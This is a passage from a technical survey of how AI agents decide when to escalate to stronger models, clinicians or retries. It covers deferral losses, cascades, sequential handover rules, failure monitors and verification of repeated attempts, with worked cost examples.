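Mao and colleagues also bound how much worse the deferral rule can be than the best one when training does not fully minimize the surrogate loss. For the logarithmic loss, ignoring a term for the limits of the chosen type of model, the excess deferral loss is at most √2 × (number of fallbacks + 1) × √(excess surrogate loss). With an excess surrogate loss of 0.0001, that is about 0.03 for one fallback and 0.08 for five. The guarantee weakens as fallbacks are added, though actual results may be much better than the bound.

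These methods train the model and the deferral rule together, which a developer who rents models cannot do. Two-stage methods keep all the models fixed and train only the router. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended realizable consistency to several fallbacks, for joint training and, under further assumptions, for two-stage training. For joint training, their proof does not cover the usual logarithmic loss when there are two or more fallbacks, so a developer who wants this guarantee has to use a different loss.

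Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* that when one fallback is best on most cases, a fixed router can learn to send almost everything to it and neglect a specialist that is better on a few. Using the router is then only slightly better than having none. Their method, MILD, sets a separate safety margin for each fallback during training, so that rarely useful fallbacks still influence the routing rule. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, they report that MILD sent suitable questions to small language models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, while earlier methods overused an expensive general model.

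### Cascades of fixed models

A cascade tries models in order of cost, with a rule for when to move to the next. For commercial language models, the usual starting point is FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou described in 2023. It sends a query to a cheap model first, then uses a small trained scorer to estimate from the query and answer how reliable the answer is. If the score is too low, FrugalGPT tries a more expensive model. It uses labelled examples to choose the list of models and the thresholds that give the highest accuracy within a budget. In the best case, it matched GPT-4, then the strongest model available, at 98% lower cost.

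FrugalGPT's scorer estimates p for the current answer, but it doesn't estimate whether the next model will do better on the same query. The later models do affect the thresholds, which the developer tunes on the results of the whole cascade.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when that omission matters. Their optimal rule for two models is the cost rule again, so it depends on both models' chances of being right. The loss from a wrong decision equals the gap between the two sides of that rule. Mistakes on near ties do little harm, so a router only has to be reliable where the models differ a lot.

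So confidence alone gives the best trade-off if ranking the cases by p gives the same order as ranking them by p − q. This happens, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every case. In the claims example, the order by p is missing documents, long policies, routine. The order by p − q is long policies, routine, missing documents, so confidence alone isn't enough.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three settings where the orders should differ, all in image classification.

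In the first case, the second model was a specialist. A small general classifier covered all the ImageNet categories, and a larger model had trained on every dog picture but only a small fraction of the others, such as 4% or 2%. A rule based on the small model's confidence sent the specialist difficult pictures of all kinds, including many that the small model was better at classifying. When the larger model had trained on all the pictures, also considering its confidence gave almost no advantage.

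In the second case, the researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. Neither model can do better than chance on such images, but the first model is unsure about them, so a confidence rule escalates them to the second model for no benefit. Claims with missing documents are similar.

The third is a shift between training and use. Some categories had 500 training images and others had 50, while the test set contained all categories equally. The larger model did better on the rare categories, and a rule based only on the small model's confidence missed much of this advantage.

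#### Predicting the second model's advantage

Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small network to predict the second model's advantage from the first model's output, because running both models to compare their confidence would cancel the cascade's savings. To get training data, they run both models once on labelled examples and record a target for each. In the most direct version, the target is 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. In use, the cascade runs the first model and the small network, and calls the second model only if the predicted advantage is higher than the price of calling that model.

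This is called a post-hoc rule because it leaves both models unchanged. It can work even though its only input is the first model's probabilities. For example, the small network can learn that the specialist will help when those probabilities are split between two breeds of dog, but probably won't when they are split between two kinds of boat. The first model's confidence may be the same in both cases, but the probabilities are on different labels.

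Post-hoc rules gave a better trade-off than confidence in all three settings, at least over part of the range. But if the router can't detect a pattern in the second model's errors, it can do no better than predict an average q, and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold. The router may also overfit its training examples if the second model's advantage is hard to predict. This happened with a specialist trained on 8% of the non-dog images, even though the router had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units.

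An agent's router would naturally use other inputs besides token probabilities, such as the type of claim or the length of the policy. In the claims example, the type of claim would be enough. The experiments provide little evidence about how easily a router could predict one language model's advantage over another on a long task, where useful categories are less obvious than a category like dogs.

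### Choosing between an AI and a clinician

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, applies this idea to medical images. It learns when to rely on an existing diagnostic AI and when to leave the decision to clinicians. It uses the AI's confidence scores, the clinicians' decisions and the true diagnoses from past cases to find the ranges of scores in which the clinicians do better. It doesn't retrain the AI or need the images.

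The largest test used breast scans from the UK, where two readers normally work independently and a third settles disagreements, as ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* explains. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this process without missing more cancers. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, which appears to describe an earlier version, reports that clinicians would have had 66% fewer images to read. The system also produced 40% fewer false positives than the AI alone while detecting as many cancers.

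A system can beat both the clinicians and the AI only if they make different mistakes and it can predict which of them is more likely to be right. That is good evidence for estimating q as well as p. However, Google DeepMind calls the medical settings hypothetical. The clinicians had read the scans during routine screening, and the calculation assumes that they would read just as well if they saw only the cases that CoDoC passed to them.

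Later work supports parts of this. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at recognising early stages. A decision model that combined the two reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

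Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a prospective study of live screening in which radiologists read only about a third of the scans and an AI cleared the rest as low-risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, but the share of women called back for more tests rose by nearly as much. The study is a weak test of the idea because its rule used a cut-off on the AI's risk score and did not estimate how well a radiologist would do on each scan. It shows that an AI can take over most of the reading, but not that CoDoC's reduction in false positives would also occur in a clinic.

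### Asking without accepting the answer

The methods described so far treat the answer from whoever takes over as final. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction for numerical predictions. An assessor who always estimates repair costs 20% too high looks inaccurate, but an agent that knows this can correct the estimate, so asking the assessor may be well worth the fee.

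Their system has a prediction of its own, h. It can either use h or buy an expert's answer, M, and then predict

M + Δ(M − h),

where Δ is a correction that depends on how far the expert disagrees with the system. The system learns a separate correction for each expert, and can also borrow from the corrections it has learned for others. It decides whether to buy, and how it will correct the answer, before it sees M.

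At first the corrections are poor, so a useful expert may not seem worth the money. If the system then stops asking that expert, it never collects the data it needs to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues address this by rating experts optimistically while their corrected accuracy is still uncertain. Under their assumptions, the average gap in performance between their router and an ideal one shrinks towards zero over time.

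They tested the method on one synthetic stream of predictions and three based on weather records, against seven methods that use the expert's answer without correcting it. The method had the lowest combined squared error and fees on all four. For the German weather station at Jena, it averaged 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best alternative. But at the standard fee it asked the expert in every scored round there, so this result shows the value of correcting answers but doesn't test choosing when to ask. When they raised the fee fiftyfold, it asked in only 0.1% of rounds, and its lead almost disappeared (4.174 against 4.182).

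The method also requires the true value after every round, which a weather forecaster gets. A claims agent may not learn for months, if ever, that a decision was wrong. A "yes" or "no" on coverage also leaves much less room for correction than a temperature does.

The system can also give advice to the expert. In Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues' *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system chooses an expert and what extra information to get for that expert, and the expert's answer is final. A weaker expert with the right document may be a better choice than a stronger one without it. For each input, the best policy works out which extra information, if any, is most worthwhile for each expert, then compares the experts assuming each has it.

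They tested this on fact-checking, with three language models and four ways of retrieving passages, and on fraud detection, where the system could buy details such as the payment method or the device. Their method had the lowest average cost at every price, but the margins were small. On fact-checking, for example, the average cost was 0.576, against 0.584 for a standard surrogate that treats each pair of expert and source as a separate option.

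Deciding what to send with a question is part of the routing decision, and this general result may be the more useful one for an agent. The stronger model is 55% accurate on claims with missing documents when it works from the file as it stands. If the agent could first request the missing page, q would change, and the best choice might too.

### Finding out how good the fallback is

These methods need data that a simple threshold doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues note that training examples are expensive because each one needs both the human's answer and the correct one. In their X-ray example, the correct answer might be the one that three or more radiologists agree on, while the human's answer comes from a radiologist outside that group.

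The same arrangement would be expensive for insurance. Measuring a success rate of about 95% to within three percentage points takes around 200 cases. Each case needs three reviewers to establish the truth and a fourth whose accuracy is being measured, so a single kind of claim would require 800 reviews, or $9,600 at $12 each.

A model is much cheaper to assess, because a developer can run it on any number of cases. Testing the stronger model on 200 claims with missing documents would cost $100, plus $7,200 to establish the right answers. In the first table, not sending those claims to the stronger model saves $1.05 per check compared with the better threshold, so the test would pay for itself after about 7,000 checks. The developer can reuse the labelled claims when a new model comes out, and needs some of them anyway to measure the accuracy of the agent's own model.

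Ordinary operating records contain the fallback's answers only for cases that the agent escalated, so they can't show how the fallback would have done on the others. If an agent never sends long policies to the stronger model, for example, its records can't show whether that model handles them better. Sending a small random sample of all cases to each fallback provides the missing data, though some of those escalations will be unnecessary for the case at hand.

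Developers can somewhat reduce the amount of data they need. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues assume that the developer knows how each expert does on every example without extra information, but buys the extra information for only some examples. Their method uses the free results to improve its estimates of the paid ones. Suppose an expert with a certain document is wrong 10% of the time when a reference expert is right, and 60% of the time when the reference is wrong. If the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, the expert's overall error rate with the document is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 20%. The developer can measure the reference's error rate on every example and needs the paid data only for the 10% and 60% figures. In a simulation where the reference was informative, this cut the variance of the estimate by 47.5% compared with using the paid examples alone.

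It makes sense to check first whether q varies enough to matter. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that routing on confidence was highly competitive when the second model was a good generalist. A developer could label a modest sample of low-confidence cases, split it by type and compare the two models on each type. If the fallback performs about equally well on every type, a fixed threshold is enough.

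### One case at a time

The deferral loss also treats every decision as separate, a weakness that more data would not fix. It averages over independent cases, with a fixed penalty for each error. A developer can limit the share of cases that go to a person, as Mozannar and colleagues do, but the cases still don't affect one another.

The steps of an agent's run affect one another. An error in the coverage check does less harm if the payout step would expose it, and more if every later step builds on it, so L depends on what comes next. If a reviewer corrects the facts at the first step, the agent's model is also more likely to be right at the other four. Comparing p and q at the first step alone misses this benefit. Ren and colleagues found the same dependence in their robot planner and had to treat the whole plan as one case. A router trained on separate coverage checks can't learn that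 an early question would have made a later one unnecessary, because its training data doesn't connect the two.

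## Decide from the whole run so far

An agent gathers evidence as it works, so routing can also involve deciding when to hand over. At any step the agent can hand over now, or continue and hand over later if the run goes badly. Waiting may waste money on extra steps, and the agent may meanwhile do damage that the fallback can't repair. But the agent may also turn out not to need help.

### Deferring before things go wrong

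Treating a long illness has this structure, because each choice of drug affects which drugs will work later. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) starts with an automated policy, a fixed rule that chooses a treatment based on the patient's current condition. At each step, the method decides whether a clinician should choose instead.

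The method estimates how the patient will do if the clinician chooses now, and how the patient will do if the automated policy chooses now and the clinician can still intervene one step later. Both estimates allow for further deferrals. The method defers to the clinician if it is likely enough that the benefit of asking now instead of later will exceed the clinician's fee. After a deferral, the automated policy takes back control at the next step.

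To predict these outcomes, Joshi and colleagues use past records to estimate how likely each treatment is to lead to each new condition. They do this separately for each time step, since a patient's response can change. Limited records fit many possible sets of probabilities, so the method samples multiple sets and works backwards through each one from the last step. It then estimates the chance that asking now is better as the share of sampled sets in which asking now gives the better result.

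They also tested a version that considers only the next reward. Higher scores are better, and the brackets show how often each method deferred:

| Setting | Automated policy alone | Expert alone | Next reward only | Whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic task | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 (100%) | 8.0 (51%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 (41%) | 36.9 (40%) |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 (53%) | 14.8 (34%) |
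| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

In the synthetic task, one of eight states subtracts five points and each of the others adds one. The automated policy makes its mistakes in three of the states that add a point, and those mistakes do harm only by making the bad state more likely later. When asking carried no penalty, the version that considered only the next reward deferred only in the bad state, which was too late. The full method deferred in the three states that led there.

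Looking further ahead made almost no difference in the diabetes simulator, where treatments take effect quickly. It made a large difference for HIV, where the virus can develop resistance over years. The HIV scores are estimates from past records, because the method wasn't used to treat patients. A claims agent that misreads a date in the first step is closer to the HIV case, since the error may not matter until the agent calculates the payout.

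The method needs a model of how the task unfolds. Such a model is feasible for a simulator with 13 levels of blood glucose and 25 treatments, but a coding agent's situation includes every file it has read or changed, which is far too much to list.

### A running belief in success

Shaikh reduces the situation to one number, p, the chance that the agent's final answer will be right given everything it has observed so far.

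The update is easiest to follow in odds, p/(1 − p). Each new signal multiplies the odds by the ratio of how common it is in successful runs to how common it is in failing ones. Suppose that 60% of runs succeed, so the odds start at 1.5. A failed test that is three times as common in failing runs lowers the odds to 0.5, so p drops to 33%. If the agent then passes a test that is twice as common in successful runs, the odds rise to 1 and p to 50%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

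log-odds now = log-odds at the start + the sum of log(ratio) over all signals so far.

The ratios come from labelled runs, so a signal such as token entropy can serve as evidence without being a calibrated probability. However, the sum assumes that signals are independent once the outcome is known. If an agent repeats the same failing command ten times, the formula counts ten pieces of evidence when there is only one. Shaikh expects real systems to replace the formula with a trained predictor that uses the whole history.

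Next comes the threshold. Let T be the total number of steps, t the number already done and κ the cost of each further step. Finishing the run costs (T − t)κ + (1 − p)L on average, and handing over costs c + (1 − q)L. (Shaikh writes γ for c.) So handing over is cheaper when

p < q − c/L + (T − t)κ/L.

The first two terms are the cost rule from before, and the last adds the price of the unfinished work. With q = 0.9, L = $100, c = $10, κ = $0.20 and T = 50, the threshold falls steadily over the run:

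| Steps done | Cost of the remaining steps | Hand over if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | 0.90 |
| 25 | $5 | 0.85 |
| 40 | $2 | 0.82 |
| 50 | $0 | 0.80 |

An agent that starts with p = 0.85 would hand over before doing anything, because finishing the run costs $25 on average and handing over costs $20.

#### The value of waiting

A third plan is to work a little longer and then decide. Suppose the same agent can run an informative test after five steps. The test has an 80% chance of passing, which would raise p to 0.98, and a 20% chance of failing, which would lower p to 0.33. If it passes, the agent finishes the run, which costs another $9 for the other 45 steps and $2 for the remaining risk of error. If it fails, the agent hands over for $20. Including $1 for the first five steps, the expected cost of this plan is $1 + 0.8 × $11 + 0.2 × $20 = $13.80, which is $6.20 less than handing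 over at the start.

The test doesn't raise p on average, since 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.33 is still 0.85. Shaikh proves that this holds for any accurate running belief. The test is useful only because the next choice can depend on its result.

Choosing when to stop collecting evidence and act is called an optimal-stopping problem, and it is again solved backwards from the last step. At the last step, the agent hands over if p is below q − c/L. One step earlier, it compares the cost of handing over with the cost of one more step plus the average cost of the best choice after that. Repeating this comparison back to the first step gives a threshold for every step.

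These thresholds can differ greatly from those in the table. Shaikh ran a simulation of 40 steps in which the penalty for each step was only 0.2% of the penalty for an error. The best thresholds rose slowly from 0.02 to 0.08 and then jumped to 0.75 at the last step. Because the penalty per step was so small, it made sense to keep going in almost any state and decide at the end. The simple formula set its first threshold at 0.83, although only 60% of runs would have succeeded, so it handed over 62% of runs after the first step. It reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for the best thresholds, and used about 16% more compute than they did.

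A constant threshold tuned in advance reached 95.8% with the same compute as the best schedule. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit without solving the stopping problem, though the simulated signals were strong and fitted the theory's assumptions exactly.

### What a wrong belief costs

In practice the agent has only an estimate of p. Shaikh bounds the extra cost this causes, compared with an agent that makes perfect use of the same signals:

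extra cost per run ≤ L × average gap between the estimated p and the true p.

If L is $100 and the estimate is off by 0.03 on average, the agent loses at most $3 per run on average. The error changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the estimated and true values of p. The true p is then no farther from the threshold than from the estimate, and near the threshold the two choices cost almost the same.

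The bound holds only when the threshold is set at the break-even point. Suppose the break-even point at the last step is 0.75, but the developer has set the threshold to 0.50. If the true p is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51, the agent keeps a case that it would have handed over had the estimate been correct. This costs an extra $26, although the bound is only $2.

Low calibration error doesn't guarantee a small gap, because a calibrated estimate can still leave out evidence from the run. Shaikh recommends the Brier score instead, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It penalises both miscalibration and omitted evidence. The extra cost is at most L times the square root of the amount by which the estimate's Brier score exceeds the ideal.

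Shaikh concludes from this that improving the estimate matters more than improving the decision rule. The simulation only partly supports this. The tuned constant threshold did about as well as the best schedule, but the simple formula did clearly worse with the same beliefs. The bound can't account for that loss because it only compares handing over now with finishing the run, and leaves out the option to wait.

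#### A small test on code

Shaikh also tried part of the method on 257 short Python tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote each program token by token, and a 7-billion-parameter model could take over. The running belief used averages of three token-level scores. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of a program to 0.76 at the end, so early decisions relied on weaker evidence.

With a constant threshold, the system handed 37% of tasks to the large model, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7% of all tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. The system generated about as many tokens as the small model would have alone. A router that let the small model finish every program before escalating needed 41% more tokens than that to reach 75%. These counts don't distinguish between the two models' tokens, so they don't show what either system would cost to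 run.

The stopping rule assumes a constant q, but the large model's q was lower on tasks that the small one failed. It solved only 54 of those 97 tasks, a q of about 0.56, compared with 0.81 overall. The test also didn't try a threshold that changes over time, so the evidence for the value of waiting still comes only from the simulation.

### False alarms over many steps

A monitor that checks a run after every step has many chances to be wrong. If each check flags 5% of good runs and the checks are independent, 20 checks will flag 64% of good runs at least once.

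*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) limits false alarms over the whole run. After each step, it estimates how much more common the sequence of monitor scores so far is among failing runs than among successful ones. This ratio contains the same information as Shaikh's running belief, but *E-valuator* bases its cut-off on a limit on false alarms rather than on costs.

To set the cut-off, Sadhuka and colleagues record the highest ratio that each successful run in a labelled sample reached, then choose a value that few of those runs exceed. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the method will flag at most 5% of successful runs needs at least 59 successful runs to set the cut-off. Estimating the ratios takes more runs, and a few hundred labelled ones were enough in the experiments. Ren and colleagues set a cut-off for robot plans in much the same way, using the lowest score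 in each plan.

The guarantee doesn't cover how many failing runs the method catches. With an uninformative monitor, the method could meet the limit by hardly ever stopping a run. In one of the better results, an agent that stopped when flagged kept 90% of its original accuracy and used 80% of the tokens. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on L, which the method doesn't use.

### Explore first, then choose a model

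An agent can choose a model once, after a short exploration, instead of reconsidering the choice at every step. In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model works on a software bug for a fixed number of turns, such as three, looking for the relevant files and running tests. A value model then reads this partial run and estimates how likely the cheap model is to fix the bug. If the estimate is high enough, the cheap model continues. If not, a strong model starts again from the original bug report.

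Son and colleagues argue that the report alone often can't show how hard a bug is, since the same symptom may come from a typo or from a flaw that runs through several modules. They prove that a router with access to the partial run can do at least as well as one with only the report. Let U₁ and U₂ be the benefit, after costs, of using the cheap and the strong model, and let Z be whatever the router knows. The best possible average result is

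V(Z) = E[max(E[U₁ | Z], E[U₂ | Z])],

where E[U₁ | Z] is the average benefit of the cheap model across cases that look the same to the router. Adding information to Z never lowers V, because the router could always ignore it.

Suppose half of the bugs with similar reports are typos and half are deep flaws. The cheap model fixes 90% of the typos and 30% of the flaws. The strong model fixes 90% of both, but its extra cost per bug is worth 0.2 of a fix. A router that has only the report always chooses the strong model, because its net benefit is 0.7 per bug (0.9 − 0.2) and the cheap model's is 0.6. If the first three turns reveal the type of bug, the router can use the cheap model on typos for a benefit of 0.9 and the strong model on flaws for 0.7, which raises the average to 0.8.

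The theorem leaves out the work spent exploring, which is wasted whenever the strong model restarts. It also applies only to a router that uses its information optimally. A learned router may pick up accidental patterns in its training runs, and extra input adds more of these patterns.

Son and colleagues' results show both outcomes. They measured the area under the curve of bugs fixed against cost, scaled so that a router with a score of 1 would fix as many bugs as the strong model at the cheap model's price. The strong model was Gemini 3 Pro. The main test used 100 held-out issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects:

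| Cheap model | Best simple router using the report | Value model using the report | Value model after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.565 | 0.549 | 0.694 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.476 | 0.627 | 0.750 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, the value model was ahead of the simple routers even before any exploration, and three turns of exploration added another 0.12. Exploring was also cheap, since a complete run of either cheap model cost less than five cents, compared with about 78 cents per issue for Gemini 3 Pro.

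On a second set of artificial bugs, using the partial run made routing worse for one pair. With GPT-5-mini, the score fell from 0.63 when routing used the report to 0.55 when it was done after three turns. Son and colleagues suggest this happened because the training and test bugs came from different code repositories.

Even the gains on SWE-bench Verified are hard to explain. The value model's AUROC for predicting the cheap model's success was about 0.6 both with and without the partial run, in line with other evidence that early warning signs are weak. Son and colleagues think its scores may instead identify issues on which the two models differ. The gains could also be luck. Gemini 3 Pro fixes only about eight more issues in 100 than DeepSeek-V3.2, and the gains are measured relative to that gap, so one or two issues can change them noticeably.

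### A one-way handover

In *TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026), a cheap model starts the task, and a strong one can take over after any step and finish from where the cheap one left off.

Training data for this decision is hard to get, because the direct approach would run the strong model from every intermediate step of every training run. Lei and Huang instead run each model only once, from the start. When the cheap model fails and the strong one succeeds, a third model, the teacher, reads both runs and marks a window of steps in which failure already looks likely but recovery still seems possible. The teacher can mark steps 6 to 8, for example, without having to choose a single step as the right answer.

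The router keeps a running total of warning signs, such as repeated actions, invalid commands, uncertainty about the next action and a lack of progress. Each task has an unknown handover point on this scale. A teacher's window shows that the total passed this point somewhere between the window's start and end. If both models succeed, the point must lie above the cheap model's final total. From these examples, the router learns a score:

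score = chance that the strong model would succeed from the start × chance that the warning signs have passed the handover point.

The strong model takes over permanently when the score reaches a threshold. Lei and Huang use a separate set of tasks to choose the threshold that solves the most tasks within a budget. If the threshold is 0.20 and the strong model has a 60% chance of success, the router hands over once the estimated probability that the total has passed the handover point is at least one third.

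#### Simulation and household tasks

In a simulation, each task had ten steps and needed at least eight correct actions. A step cost 1 with the cheap model and 3 with the strong one. At an average cost of about 16, the one-way router succeeded on 73.5% of tasks. Choosing a model before the start reached 62.4%, using the strong model for single steps reached 63.0%, and a router modelled on SWE-Router reached 66.1%. The one-way router still reached 71.4% without the task's description, but only 66.6% without the warning signs, so most of its advantage came from watching the run. The simulation suits this method, because runs go off track gradually and the strong model is better at getting them back.

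Lei and Huang then tested it on 274 household tasks in ALFWorld, with models of 9 and 27 billion parameters. They measured compute by counting model calls, weighted by model size.

| Policy | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 48 | 99 |
| Strong model for single uncertain steps | 110 | 177 |
| Explore, then continue or restart | 115 | 190 |
| Handover after 16 actions | 137 | 181 |
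| Handover when the score is high | 159 | 183 |
| Strong model alone | 163 | 208 |

The most useful comparison is with handing over after a fixed 16 actions, because the strong model also continues from the current state in that case. The adaptive policy, which uses the run so far to decide when to hand over, solved 22 more tasks at nearly the same cost, a gain of eight percentage points (95% interval about three to 13). However, 174 of the original records lacked the uncertainty signal. In a new set of runs with complete signals, the adaptive policy's lead shrank to 153 solved tasks against 141, and it cost about 8% more.

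The router was also only 12% cheaper than using the strong model throughout. The cheap model solves just 48 tasks alone, which limits the possible savings. The router handed over 254 of the 274 tasks, usually after about eight actions. These handovers turned 113 failures into successes and two successes into failures.

The exact handover step mattered less than the method might suggest. Lei and Huang tested forced handovers at three points on 75 tasks that the cheap model had failed and the strong one had solved. The strong model solved 52 when it took over at the teacher's recommended step, 56 when it took over three actions earlier and 47 when it took over three actions later. The router may therefore only need to avoid waiting too long.

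The designs differ in how often they make the decision and in whether the first model gets control back:

| Design | What it decides | When | Does control return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Whether an expert chooses the next action | At every step | Yes, after one step |
| Shaikh | Whether a stronger model takes over | At every step | No |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | Whether to flag the run as failing | After every step | No, if the flag ends the run |
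| Son and colleagues | Whether to continue or restart with a stronger model | Once, after a few turns | No |
| Lei and Huang | Whether a stronger model finishes the run | At every step until handover | No |

ReDAct, the two-model agent described earlier, also returns control to the small model after each step. That works well if the small model needs only occasional help, but a model that is weak throughout the task may soon get stuck again.

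### What the fallback takes over

Timing also affects q, because the fallback may have to take over a half-finished task. It is an open question whether the fallback should continue or start again, and the answer seems to depend on the task.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied handoffs from a cheap model to a strong one on SWE-bench Verified, using one Claude pair and one GPT pair. When the strong model continued with the cheap model's full history, it recovered less than half of the difference in quality between them. For the Claude pair, continuing fixed 69% of bugs at $1.61 each, while discarding the cheap model's work and restarting fixed 79% at $0.90 each, including the cost of the abandoned attempt. For the GPT pair, restarting also fixed more bugs (84% against 68%) but cost more ($0.51 against $0.36).

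Much of the problem seems to come from the record of the cheap model's work. When Ganz and colleagues removed that record but kept the model's edits to the code, the strong GPT model fixed 80% of bugs. A strong model that reads a long, mistaken line of reasoning may follow it. This result supports restarting, as SWE-Router does. It also means that Shaikh's treatment of q as a constant is too simple, since q depends on how much the fallback inherits and how good it is.

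A restart isn't always possible. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. A fallback that started again would pay twice. The fallback has to continue from the current state, keep the choices the user has confirmed and complete only what is missing. This gives an agent a reason to hand over before it takes such an action, even if more evidence would come afterwards.

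Another option is to begin with the strong model and hand over to the cheap one when the hard part is done. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, found that this direction usually gave a better trade-off on long coding tasks. For example, Kimi K3 alone solved 73.5% of one set. When it handed over to a much smaller model 45% of the way through, the pair solved 72.6% at 61.5% lower cost. (The cost figures count models that can run on a local machine as free.)

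There is no way to tell during a run that it is 45% complete, so the agent needs evidence of progress. In successful handovers, the strong model had usually produced and tested a working draft, leaving a narrow task such as fixing one known fault. Li and colleagues trained a small detector to recognise this stage. Across 11 pairs of models and two sets of tasks, using the detector cut costs by 66% on average while largely preserving accuracy.

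An earlier attempt left the decision to the strong models. Given a description of the same signs, Kimi K3 never handed over in 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 handed over in six and GPT-5.6 Sol handed over in all 113.

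## Try again and check the result

An agent can also respond to a predicted failure by having the same model try again and keeping an attempt that passes a check. Language models usually sample their output at random, so another attempt can turn out differently. The check may be a set of tests, a database lookup or a second model acting as a judge. This approach doesn't need a stronger model or a human reviewer, and most of the engineering work goes into the check.

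### How much another attempt adds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k attempts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.60, two attempts reach 84% and five reach 99%.

These figures hold only if every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, but allowing two attempts raises the success rate to 99% on the easy tasks and 51% on the hard ones, which is 75% overall. Most of the tasks that fail the first time are hard, so a retry after one failure succeeds only 37.5% of the time, and this is the q to use in the cost rule. After two failures, the success rate of another retry drops to 31%.

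Real tasks can differ even more in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) looked at 128 competition mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

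### Checks that make mistakes

A successful attempt is useful only if the agent can recognise it. Suppose a check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers from a model with p = 0.60, it passes 57 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 88% of the answers that pass are right.

More attempts can't raise that 88%. They only make it more likely that the check accepts something. If s is the chance that it accepts an attempt (0.65 here), Iyengar shows that an agent with up to k attempts ends with a right answer with probability

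0.88 × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

With checking, the success rate is 57% for one attempt, 77% for two and 84% for three. One checked attempt does worse than an unchecked one because the check rejects a few right answers and the agent has nothing to replace them with. A real coding agent's success rate likewise fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a model screened its only attempt.

If tasks differ in difficulty, the ceiling is lower. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, an agent that retries until the check accepts an answer is right on 82% of tasks. An answer also becomes less trustworthy the longer the agent takes to find it:

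| Attempt that first passes the check | Share of tasks | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 88% |
| Second | 18% | 77% |
| Third | 8% | 70% |
| Fourth | 4% | 68% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in real answers that human experts regraded. So an agent that passes a check after several rejections has good reason to escalate anyway.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much retrying can help on short programming tasks. They used each task's ordinary tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to find out which programs were actually correct. When they applied a penalty for wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for a weak model it could be zero. Some weak models could not match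 a single attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many attempts they made, because too many of the programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong.

Strong models make fewer errors, but those errors are harder to catch. In Iyengar's data, the ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models more often make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A developer who upgrades the model should therefore remeasure the check's error rates.

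### Choosing among completed attempts

If a check only passes or fails each attempt, the agent may as well stop at the first pass. Making more attempts after that is worthwhile only if something can rank the ones that pass. Iyengar shows that picking at random from several accepted attempts is no more accurate than taking the first, and on programming contest problems stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget.

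The benefit of extra attempts depends heavily on how well the system ranks them. In *SWE-World* (2026), a trained model predicted a test report for each of eight completed patches, and the system submitted the most promising one. This raised the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier ranking models reached about 59% with the same eight attempts.

A developer can also rank attempts by how much they agree with each other, without a trained judge. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, generated four patches per bug and chose the one most similar to the others. They measured similarity by which of the model's internal sub-networks were active as it read each patch. This fixed 48.2% of bugs on average, compared with 44.9% for a random choice. Comparing the text of the patches instead fixed 48.0%, so a developer could start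 with that.

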